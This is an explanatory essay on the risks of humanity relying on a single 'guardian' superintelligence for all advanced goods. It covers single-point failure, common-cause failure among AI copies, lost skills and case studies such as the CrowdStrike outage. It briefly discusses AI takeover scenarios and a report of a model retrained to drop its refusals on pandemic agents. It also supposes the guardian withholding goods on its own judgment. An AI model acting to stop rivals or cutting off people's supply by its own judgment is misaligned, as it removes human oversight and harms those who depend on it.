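# The risks of depending on a single AI for all advanced technology

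## What would it mean for humanity to get all its advanced goods from one AI?

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligent AI, far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, whose job is to protect humanity from catastrophic technologies, including by stopping anyone else from developing them. In one version, the guardian also does the hazardous research itself and gives people only the results, such as a drug without the molecular biology behind it or a power plant without the physics. Under this arrangement, here called products-only supply, people would get their medicines, energy and machines from a single provider and would not know how to make them.

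The proposal responds to the fear that a new technology could destroy civilization. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and technologies can't be uninvented. His example was "easy nukes", an imagined history in which setting off a nuclear explosion takes a piece of glass, some metal and a battery instead of kilograms of fissile material that is very hard to produce. Any inventive science student could then destroy a city. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment, which means over eight thousand people in a world of eight billion.

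The vulnerable world hypothesis, the general form of this worry, holds that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably watch and stop individuals, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

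Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more skeptical in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He has not seen a data series showing that small groups can do ever more damage with bombs, germs or computer hacking, and he worries about making policy from unlikely, extreme cases. This is a fair objection to the claim that the trend is already under way, but it has less force against the possibility of one sudden discovery, which need not show up in any trend beforehand.

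### From a dangerous discovery to a single supplier

Even if the hypothesis is true, Bostrom rejects a general halt to invention. He argues that it would require something close to an end of inventive activity everywhere, and that the resulting "permanent stagnation" would itself be an existential catastrophe. Stopping only the dangerous research is more attractive, and it sometimes works. Several scientists working towards mirror bacteria (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise) recently gave up the work and published their reasons. But the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that deep knowledge tends to have both beneficial and dangerous uses. Quantum mechanics contributed to semiconductors, much of modern molecular biology and nuclear weapons, and nobody could have had the first two without the third.

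Secrecy does not work much better. In the easy-nukes story, a government bans nuclear physics, and some of the dismissed physicists correctly guess why. Staff at the secret laboratories let things slip, and scientists abroad find the same result on their own. It is also not enough for AI systems to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain a freely available model to give far more help with pandemic agents. As long as many parties can build powerful AI, some of them will probably build one that answers dangerous requests.

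Whoever wants to keep the knowledge secret must also prevent its rediscovery, and must stop others from building machines that would rediscover it. This leads to the idea of a single guardian. An aligned AI, meaning one that reliably pursues what people want it to pursue, would watch research worldwide, block rival systems, do the hazardous work in its own facilities and release the products.

Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. A biologist would still receive the DNA she ordered, but she would not have the machine. Products-only supply extends this arrangement from one instrument to all advanced technology, and from a few providers to one.

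### Earlier versions of the idea

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) introduced the term singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Such a machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions and leaving everything else alone. A singleton is attractive because it can solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent states may be unable to solve.

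In his note, Bostrom doesn't say who would produce the goods. Under a singleton, millions of firms could still make everything, as they do now. His remark about stagnation does bear on supply, however. When a single state stagnates today, technology and scientific progress may eventually reach it from other states, but a bad singleton would have no outside source of either.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined a system about as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance, many robots and connections to robot factories. Its built-in goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and the practical scarcity of food, water, housing and computers. It would also prevent the development of technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. The nanny was meant to hold back the Singularity,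 a hypothetical runaway advance of machine intelligence, until people understood how to bring it about safely, and it would have to hand over control after 200 years. Goertzel's 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, allowed for a nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

Goertzel's AI nanny would run the factories and have a mandate to abolish scarcity, so it would supply people with goods and might be their main supplier. Yet Goertzel does not discuss whether people would go on making things themselves, or whether they could learn how the nanny's goods worked. The nanny must cede control to a more intelligent AI, not to people, so the handover would not settle these questions either. The published objections do not address what life would be like for the people the nanny supplied. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser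 and Anna Salamon argued that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly superintelligence. If they are right, building a nanny first would be no shortcut.

A 2024 version, called guardian AI, would do more than Goertzel proposed. It would predict every catastrophic risk, develop defences, monitor the entire world and permanently remain the most powerful entity in it. To keep that position, it would follow the instruction of an international institution with authority above national law and impose an "intelligence restriction", an upper limit on the intelligence of all other AI systems and of living beings, including humans. According to the proposal, nobody would suffer from the limit because it would be astronomically high. This proposal too leaves out the supply of goods, though the limit could affect it greatly. If designing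 the guardian's best products requires a mind above the limit, nobody else will ever be able to design them, however long they study.

### The case for the arrangement

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect that AI able to replace human researchers could compress decades of progress into years or months. The possible benefits they mention include medical advances that drastically extend healthy life, and enough material abundance to give everyone a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy. In a world of competing laboratories, the same acceleration would also bring new bioweapons, drone swarms and threats nobody has thought of yet. Under products-only supply, people would receive the cures while the AI kept the methods for making them, so a patient could take a drug without learning how to design a pathogen.

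The protection would also extend well beyond terrorism. Bostrom describes other ways in which a technology could ruin a civilization. It might reward whichever state attacks first, or lead millions of people to do small harms that add up to disaster. It might also carry a danger that nobody notices until an experiment goes wrong. A sole provider can decline to make the first-strike weapon and can offer a cleaner substitute for a product whose widespread use does harm. It can also take its time over experiments, because it has no rivals to beat. Bostrom asks what the leaders of the Manhattan Project would have done if their calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, with ten more years of study needed to settle the question. He thinks they might have gone ahead, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

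The alternative to this arrangement might be mass surveillance. Bostrom's answer to easy mass destruction is extremely effective policing, which he illustrates with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones. If the cost fell to about 140 dollars per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of global GDP. A guardian that kept dangerous knowledge to itself would still have to look out for rivals, but far fewer people would know enough to need watching. People who take the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously, and who dislike both stagnation and the collar, therefore have a real reason to want products-only supply.

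### What separates it from ordinary dependence

Nearly everyone already relies on goods they could not make. Very few people can synthesise insulin or repair a transformer, but this seldom troubles them because they have ways out of that dependence. They would lose those ways out if one AI supplied advanced products without the knowledge needed to make them.

One difference is that all advanced goods would come from one source. When the manufacturer of a hospital's scanners goes bankrupt, the hospital can cope because other companies still supply its electricity, drugs and telephones. If the guardian stopped, the hospital would lose all of these on the same day, along with whatever it might have used to replace them.

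Products-only supply also differs from ordinary supply because the AI deliberately withholds knowledge, so no one outside it understands its products even roughly. With an ordinary supplier, some outsider usually understands the product at least roughly, such as a former employee, a competitor's engineer or a university department. People can turn that understanding into production with effort and money.

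Finally, the guardian forbids rivals. When an ordinary monopolist raises prices or lets quality slip, competitors have a reason to enter the market. The guardian would have to keep them out, since an organisation able to make its most advanced goods could probably make the weapons too. These features also make one another worse. The ban would matter less if people knew how to make the goods, because they could start production once it lapsed, and their ignorance would matter less if a second provider had the same knowledge as the first.

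### A measure of dependence

Let V be the standard of living people have with the supply, and let F, the fallback, be the standard they could sustain if the supply stopped. The difference, V − F, is what they would lose, and it measures how dependent they are.

Suppose that living standards with the guardian (V) are 100 on an arbitrary scale, and that they were 60 before it existed. If people have kept their old farms, power stations and medical schools in working order, the standard they could maintain without it (F) is still 60, and their dependence (V minus F) is 40. A stoppage would be painful, but it would return them to where they started. Now suppose that two generations pass, the power stations rust and nobody trains as a pharmacist, so F falls to 20. Daily life looks the same because V is still 100, but dependence has doubled to 80. A stoppage would now leave people with a third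 of what they had before the guardian existed.

Dependence can also grow because the supply improves. If the guardian raises V to 200 while F stays at 60, V − F is 140, which is larger than in the case of decay. Yet a stoppage would leave people three times as well off as they would be with F at 20. F and V − F therefore need to be considered together. F measures how well off people would be after a stoppage, and V − F measures how much they would give up to avoid one, but neither measures how likely a stoppage is.

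In most cases of dependence, the natural way to raise F is to learn to make the goods at home. Here, that would defeat the purpose of the arrangement, at least for goods whose manufacture involves dangerous knowledge, so the fallback would have to use older or safer technology.

### Four risks, and what alignment leaves open

The most obvious risk is that the provider fails. Engineers call it a single-point failure when the breakdown of one part brings down everything that relies on it. Bostrom uses almost the same phrase about a world government, but he means political capture, in which an ideology or special interest takes permanent control. A sole provider could be captured in this way, and it could also break down by accident, through a software fault or physical damage.

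People may lose bargaining power even if the provider works perfectly. Under products-only supply, F is their outside option, meaning what they would have if they made no deal with the provider. As F falls, whoever directs the provider can ask for more in return for continued delivery.

Withheld supply means goods that the provider could deliver but does not, either by its own choice or on someone else's order. Unlike in a breakdown, the factories are still running or could be.

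The remaining risk is that people cannot undo the arrangement. Lock-in means that leaving a provider would leave people worse off than staying on bad terms. Goertzel considered the objection that somebody might spot a fatal flaw shortly after the AI nanny's launch, when it was too late to correct the mistake. His entire answer was "Oops." He had already conceded that the project carried risks, and argued that the question was whether it was better than the alternatives.

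An aligned AI, one that truly wants what people want, would not use its monopoly against humanity, which is the most frightening risk. It would also take care not to break, so alignment lowers the other risks too. But good aims do not guarantee correct calculations or sound hardware. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, for example, American scientists made a serious error that had nothing to do with their motives. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

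An aligned provider could also stop supplying goods because it was ordered to. If alignment means obeying some legitimate authority, that authority can order the provider to cut off a region or a group, and an aligned provider would comply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accordingly lists takeover by the humans who control a superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI.

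Or the provider might conclude, for good reasons, that it should stop. It might discover, for example, a way to turn its household energy source into a weapon. Goertzel's nanny is forbidden to do anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, so it might well withdraw the device, and its designers might approve. An aligned system would presumably weigh the harm of withdrawal and give as much warning as it safely could. But the people who lost their energy supply could not check its reasoning, because it keeps the relevant physics from them, and how they fared afterwards would depend on F.

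The timing of any preparation therefore matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that rapid progress creates, but that certain solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. An agreement about what people will remain able to make for themselves seems to be such a solution. Keeping a pharmaceutical industry going is easier than rebuilding one after its last chemists have died, and people who already depend on the guardian would have a lower F when they negotiated.

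## What happens if the only provider breaks down?

Because all advanced goods would come from the guardian, a breakdown would cut off medicines, electricity, food and repair services at the same time, and no other part of the economy could make up for the loss.

A breakdown could make people lose control even if nobody seizes power. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that disruption alone can make people lose control in this sense, without any AI gaining it.

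### Why the losses would come together

Suppose that an economy has ten essential sectors, each with its own supplier, and that each supplier has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in any year. There would be about ten failures per century, mostly one at a time, with nine working sectors to help the tenth. If all ten sectors shared one supplier with the same chance of failure, the expected number of sector failures would still be ten per century, but all ten would happen in the same year. With separate suppliers, the chance of losing all ten sectors in a given year would be one in a hundred billion billion.

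Sectors already depend partly on one another, since hospitals need electricity and power stations need telephones. During a worldwide computer outage in July 2024, the American Hospital Association (2024) reported that hospitals were delaying, diverting or cancelling some procedures. The outage also affected some hospitals indirectly by taking down local emergency call centres. If every sector relied on the same AI provider, this partial dependence would become complete.

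A provider can also fail while it continues to deliver. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists two single-point failures: the restaurant chain KFC relied on one depot, and the MCAS flight-control software of Boeing's 737 MAX relied on one sensor. A depot that stops is easy to notice, but the aircraft's faulty sensor kept sending readings, and the software acted on them without checking another source. A guardian with a mistaken belief about toxicology could also keep shipping a harmful drug to everyone, and under products-only supply no outside chemist would know enough to catch the error early.

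### How a small yearly risk adds up

Let h be the chance that the provider fails in a given year, where a failure means a stoppage long enough for stocks to run out. If h stays constant and one year's luck does not affect the next, the chance of getting through T years safely is (1 − h)^T. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − h)^T.

If the annual chance of failure, h, is 0.1 per cent, or one failure per thousand years on average, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a millennium. To keep the chance below 10 per cent over a millennium, h would have to be about 0.01 per cent.

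A guardian that improved itself would presumably become more reliable, so a constant h may be too pessimistic. If h started at 0.1 per cent and halved every century, the total chance of failure would level off at about 18 per cent. But h could also rise as the guardian's products and factories became more complicated. Relying on the guardian for a very long time would be reasonably safe only if h started extremely low or kept falling.

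It would be hard to find out which of these is true. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend, even when it is built to tolerate faults. To be 95 per cent confident from observation alone that h is below 0.1 per cent, people would have to watch the guardian run for almost 3,000 years without a failure. Watching a thousand copies for three years would not be a substitute, because the most important failures are those that stop every copy at once. People would have to base their confidence on an understanding of the guardian's design, which they might not be able to follow.

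### Would running many copies solve the problem?

A superintelligence would surely keep many copies of itself in different places, so that when one broke, the others would take over and repair it. This protects well against fires, floods and worn-out hardware, but less well against common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate units at once. Examples include a design error present in every copy and a faulty update sent to all of them.

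Engineers can estimate the effect of shared failures with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures affects all the units at once and the rest are independent. Suppose three copies each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, and β is 5 per cent. If every failure were independent, the chance of losing all three would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The chance of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times larger.

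A fourth copy would reduce the chance of all the copies failing independently to one in a hundred million, but the chance of a shared failure would remain one in 2,000 however many copies were added. In this model, copying can reduce the risk by at most a factor of 1/β, which is 20 in the example. If each copy of the guardian had a 2 per cent chance of failing each year and β were 5 per cent, the whole system's annual chance of failure, h, would be 0.1 per cent, and the chance of total failure within a millennium would again be 63 per cent.

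The 5 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the model is crude, since a real shared fault may not affect every copy. Still, it shows that beyond a handful of copies, the risk of losing them all depends mainly on how much they have in common. The natural remedy is to give them different designs.

In multi-version programming, several people write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the majority's answer is accepted. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs.

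Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. The paper's test statistic implies that two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two inputs. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. These students found the same parts of the problem difficult, even though they had not copied from each other.

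Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent the method, and several of his former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates had been published. A later study led by NASA, with one of the critics taking part, also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. But the reply also shows that combining versions reduced failures. A single program failed on average 0.07 per cent of the time, while groups of three failed about 0.004 per cent of the time, roughly 17 times less often.

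Programs written by AI agents also tend to fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs had computed the wrong kind of circle around three points. Grouping the programs in threes and taking the majority answer still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131.

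Different designs therefore help, but much less than they would if their failures were independent. The guardian's copies would probably have more in common than these programs did, because they would share goals, knowledge and perhaps a training history. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research finding that, across many pairs of AI models, errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. More capable copies might make far fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common, so it is unclear whether h would rise or fall.

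A superintelligence would know all this and could deliberately look for shared faults. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers already do so, instead of relying on separate designs to differ by chance. The guardian would probably be much better at the search than any human engineer, which is a good reason to expect a low β. But if all its copies held the same false belief about physics, the search would rely on that belief too. Giving the copies different minds would make this less likely, but it would also require aligning each new design and trusting it with the dangerous knowledge.

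### Two large outages

The outage of July 2024 began with a small file from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. Its security program runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent updates about new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), an update on July 19 required the program to examine a 21st input value when the program supplied only 20. The program read past the end of the list, which crashed the computer. The mismatch had been in the software since February, but tests missed it because the test files accepted anything in the 21st position.

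Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the crash affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. Digital services were interrupted at 759 or more American hospitals, according to a study described in Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The insurer Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) covers only direct losses to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The average loss ranged from $6 million for a manufacturer to $143 million for an airline.

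These machines failed together because they ran the same program and received the same file, even though they had different owners and stood in different buildings, and so were well separated by the usual standards. After the incident, CrowdStrike began releasing such files in stages, starting with a few machines so that it can stop if those crash. A guardian could do the same with its own updates. But staged releases don't protect against a hidden fault that is already in every copy and that some outside event triggers everywhere at once.

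The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, is closer to the case of a system that repairs itself. On October 19, 2025, a fault in its Northern Virginia region disabled DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Thousands of sites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat, crashed or slowed down, according to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer.

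AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the company's precautions failed. An automatic planner regularly produced new lists of the network addresses at which computers could reach the database. Three updaters in separate locations installed these lists, so that losing one or two would do no harm. One updater became unusually slow, and while it was working, another installed a newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow updater then replaced the newer list with an old one, because it had checked its list's age only at the start. The second updater deleted that old list as out of date, which removed all the database's addresses. None of the updaters could then install a new list, so staff had to repair the system by hand.

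The fault came from how the updaters interacted, so it could occur only because there were several of them. No hardware had broken, and each updater had done what its designers intended.

The engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but full recovery took about twelve more. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them during the outage. When it tried to reconnect to all of them at once, the attempts timed out and went back into the queue, so it made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. A world economy that had run on one provider might be much harder to restart, because factories would need power and power stations would need parts from the factories.

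The outage also disabled internal tools that AWS's engineers needed for repairs, and customers could not open support requests for almost three hours. For about an hour and a half, users of AWS's data warehouse anywhere in the world could not log in with one common type of account, because a defect made all of its supposedly separate regions depend on a service in Virginia.

### Is uniformity itself the danger?

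When everyone uses the same system, one flaw can harm everyone at once, even if the system is better than any alternative. This monoculture argument compares shared technology to a field planted with a single variety of potato, which one disease can wipe out. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) makes this case about financial firms that build on the same few AI models. Each firm can inspect its own controls, but none can see how many others depend on the same model, and a fault in it would affect them all at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the same concern about health care and education, and warns that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they come to process information in similar ways.

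Uniformity also has advantages. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces the structure of today's AI industry to specialisation, which lets each organisation become good at one thing. A uniform system is also easier to repair, since one set of instructions can serve millions of identical machines. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives two reasons why present-day AI is less of a monoculture than it may seem. A single provider usually maintains several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. The guardian could also maintain several families of models, but its ban on rivals rules out a backup provider.

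The disagreement depends partly on whether people can recover from the worst case. If they can, it makes sense to compare average losses, and one excellent provider that fails once in ten thousand years may well be better than ten mediocre ones that fail every decade. But a single failure that people cannot recover from could outweigh thousands of good years. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even a disaster on the scale of civilization need not be existential if people survive, can rebuild enough, and keep or regain meaningful influence over their future.

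### Who would make the repairs?

The recoveries from the CrowdStrike and AWS failures are encouraging, but they were carried out by people who understood the systems. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and published instructions for fixing machines by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that customers and partners restored many systems within hours, and that about 99 per cent of the affected program's installations were online again by July 29. At AWS, engineers found the cause in 50 minutes. They had no established procedure for clearing the later jam among the servers, so they used their knowledge of the system to work one out. The Pragmatic Engineer also repeats a claim by the news site The Register that the repair took so long because experienced staff had left and taken their knowledge with them. Even if that is wrong about AWS, products-only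 supply would create a worse version of this problem by design.

The rest of the economy was also still working. The engineers had electricity and could buy food, and more than 99 per cent of Windows machines had not crashed. If the guardian broke down, the people attempting repairs would themselves be short of electricity, food and working computers.

The two cases are too pessimistic in another respect. AWS's updaters could follow only a few fixed rules, while a superintelligence could diagnose faults that nobody had foreseen, and it would probably fix nearly all of them before anyone noticed. But the breakdowns people did experience would then be the ones it had failed to fix. People without its knowledge would have to solve problems that were too hard for it, or wait for a recovery that might never come.

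The length of a breakdown matters as much as its likelihood. The average yearly loss is roughly h × D × (V − F), where h is the yearly chance of failure, D is the number of years until the supply returns, and V and F are living standards with and without the supply. If h is 0.1 per cent, V is 100 and F is 20, a ten-day stoppage would mean an average loss of about 0.002 points a year. Ten days is the time CrowdStrike's customers needed for a nearly full recovery. If people needed fifty years to rebuild what the AI had made, the average loss would be about 4 points a year, some 1,800 times as much.

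Even this formula understates the harm, because it assumes that people would fall no further than F, the standard they could sustain in the long run. Goods already delivered would keep working for a while, much as virtual servers that were already running at AWS kept running while customers could not start new ones. A power plant might last until a part wore out. If the factories needed to reach F took a year to open, a patient with a month's supply of insulin would run out long before then.

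## How well could people live without the supply?

That patient's survival would depend on whether anybody could still make insulin without the guardian. The same goes for food, electricity and clean water, so the harm from a long breakdown depends mostly on F, the standard of living people could sustain by themselves. If F has fallen far enough, a permanent breakdown could kill a large part of the population.

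F would probably shrink without anyone deciding to shrink it. The guardian's insulin would be better and cheaper, so a chemist who knew how to make insulin the old way would have no customers, and students would choose other subjects. The old factory would close for the same reason. Keeping it open would cost money every year and help only if the supply stopped.

Even if F loses only 2 per cent of its value each year, it will fall from 60 to about 22 in fifty years. The real decline would be less smooth, since some skills, such as growing vegetables, would survive as hobbies, while others would vanish when the last expert died.

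F can also fall even if nobody forgets anything, because it is a standard per person. Suppose the old farms and factories could support eight billion people at a level of 60. If the guardian's food and medicine let the population grow to twelve billion, the same farms and factories would support each person at only 40. People might also stop storing food for bad years and settle in deserts that are uninhabitable without the guardian's cooling and water. And because F is an average, it doesn't show the worst cases, such as people who would die without a drug that only the guardian can make.

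### Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

The essay *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* on the website Keep the Future Human warns of "near total intellectual dependence", in which people's understanding of important technologies withers as they rely on AI. Experiments have so far tested only a small part of this prediction.

The clearest result comes from a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, described in the review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). Compared with students who practised without AI, those who used a tutor based on the AI model GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems but scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam without the tutor.

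The same review describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication themselves while an AI assessed and coached them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to lift an average performer above about five in six of their peers. A guardian could presumably coach people in older, safer technologies too, and might be the best teacher they ever had. But it could not teach them how to make its most advanced goods without revealing how those goods work.

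*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the last round. Because participants chose whether to ask, some of the difference may come from existing differences between them rather than from the help.

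*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, an online platform for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and checked which of them had entered two supervised, in-person competitions that forbid AI. The patterns are consistent with these competitions letting in people who use AI alongside practice and keeping out people who use it instead of practice. The study is observational, so it can't establish what caused the difference. Yao starts from the premise that two programmers can produce equally good work with AI even though only one of them has learned to do it. Similarly, people under the guardian in F would have to try managing alone to find out how well they could, because they couldn't tell from the quality of daily life.

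None of these studies follows experienced workers who have stopped practising altogether, as the insulin chemists would. The losses are also modest. A student who scores 17 per cent lower still knows most of the mathematics and can ask a teacher about the rest, but after two generations under the guardian there might be no teacher to ask.

### A material that was hard to make again

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material that government plants made in the 1980s for some American nuclear warheads. In 2000, officials began preparing to refurbish an old warhead, the W76, and needed more. Making it was difficult, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the office that audits the American government for Congress. The makers had kept few records, almost everyone with production expertise had left or retired, and only a small pilot plant was still standing.

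The officials knew about the problem and planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, work in the pilot plant stopped after 2003 for lack of money, and they dropped the substitute because they were confident they could make Fogbank again. An internal review of an earlier warhead had already warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". In March 2007, the officials discovered problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the trouble cost $69 million.

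The agency responsible, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), denied having lost the recipe. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said it had faced the normal difficulties of starting a complex process from scratch, made worse by retirements. The Center argued that the auditors had found bad management, not a lack of expertise. The auditors' report partly supports this, since the delay in opening the plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the whole programme.

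Bad management is probably only part of the explanation. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret Nobody Can* summarises a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. NNSA staff reconstructed the process from old records, and the new Fogbank came out purer than the old. But the warhead needed the impurity, so they had to change the process to put it back. If this account is right, following the records was not enough, because they did not make clear which features of the old process mattered.

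The agency succeeded about eight years after the decision to restart, and it considered the new material at least as good as the old. This is encouraging, but the Fogbank team needed to recover only one material, and it had money, a pilot plant, and an industrial economy to supply everything else. After the guardian broke down, people might have to recover thousands of materials at once. They would also be short of managers who know how to open a factory. GAO said problems were more likely at the Fogbank plant because it was the first new manufacturing plant at its site in thirty years.

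People had also once known how to make Fogbank, so the case shows how F can decay. It is little help in judging whether people could recreate the guardian's own products, which nobody outside would ever have understood.

### Can a whole society lose skills?

Tasmania is the best-known case of a society that may have lost technology through isolation. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that when Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while mainlanders had almost all of these and hundreds more. At the Rocky Cape site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools three to one 7,000 years ago and fifteen to one 3,000 years later. Bone tools disappeared soon afterwards.

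Henrich explains this with a model of learning. Everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most do worse than this person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The more learners there are, the more likely it is that somebody will surpass the old master and become the next generation's model. The average change in skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N),

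where N is the number of learners, α is how far a learner typically falls short, β is how much learners vary, and ε is a constant of about 0.58. Skill improves when the result is positive and decays when it is negative.

If β is 1, a skill with an α of 7 needs about 620 learners to prevent decay, and a harder skill, with an α of 9, needs about 4,550. A community of 1,000 learners would therefore keep improving at the easier skill while gradually losing the harder one.

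In this model, N is the number of people who learn a skill from one another, not the whole population. A world of billions could therefore lose the ability to make antibiotics if only a few hundred people still learned how. If the model is right, keeping a handful of experts for emergencies would not be enough to preserve the most difficult crafts.

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that learners can't all find and copy the best person on the island, and that Tasmanian groups were isolated from one another. In *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, Henrich (2006) replied that assuming they can all do so favours the survival of skills, because people who can learn only from the best person nearby belong to a smaller pool. As evidence of contact between groups, he noted that hunting with dogs spread quickly across the island and that toolmakers used stone from a quarry 80 kilometres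 away. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* reports that Read also gave counterexamples of small populations that kept very complex technology. These may be harder to dismiss.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, go further and question whether the Tasmanians lost complex technology at all. They argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one meant breaking a bone and rubbing the end on something rough, which is easier than making the baskets and seaworthy bark canoes they continued to produce. They also reviewed eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation for complex technology, and only two found that population size mattered.

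They have two objections to the model itself. In small societies, children learn mostly from their parents, and if children learn only from their parents, population size has no effect. People can also make up for the loss of gifted teachers by practising longer. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answer that the model still works if only some people learn from the best. They add that census figures are a poor measure of N when neighbouring groups share knowledge, and that several laboratory experiments support the theory, but they leave the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), Vaesen had himself found that the model "largely withstands" changes to its assumptions.

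Other laboratory results suggest the opposite. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes after seeing earlier participants' planes. The planes flew further over the generations when each person could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four, possibly because there was too much to remember.

Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that isolation destroys skills. The model may fit modern professions better than it fits hunter-gatherers, since chemistry students seek out good teachers and rarely learn the subject from their parents. But modern professions also have textbooks, films and universities, which should slow the loss of skills considerably.

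### Two countries that lost their main supplier

Cuba and North Korea relied on the Soviet Union for oil and other goods on favourable terms, which they lost around 1991. These cases are closer to a sudden stoppage than Fogbank or Tasmania.

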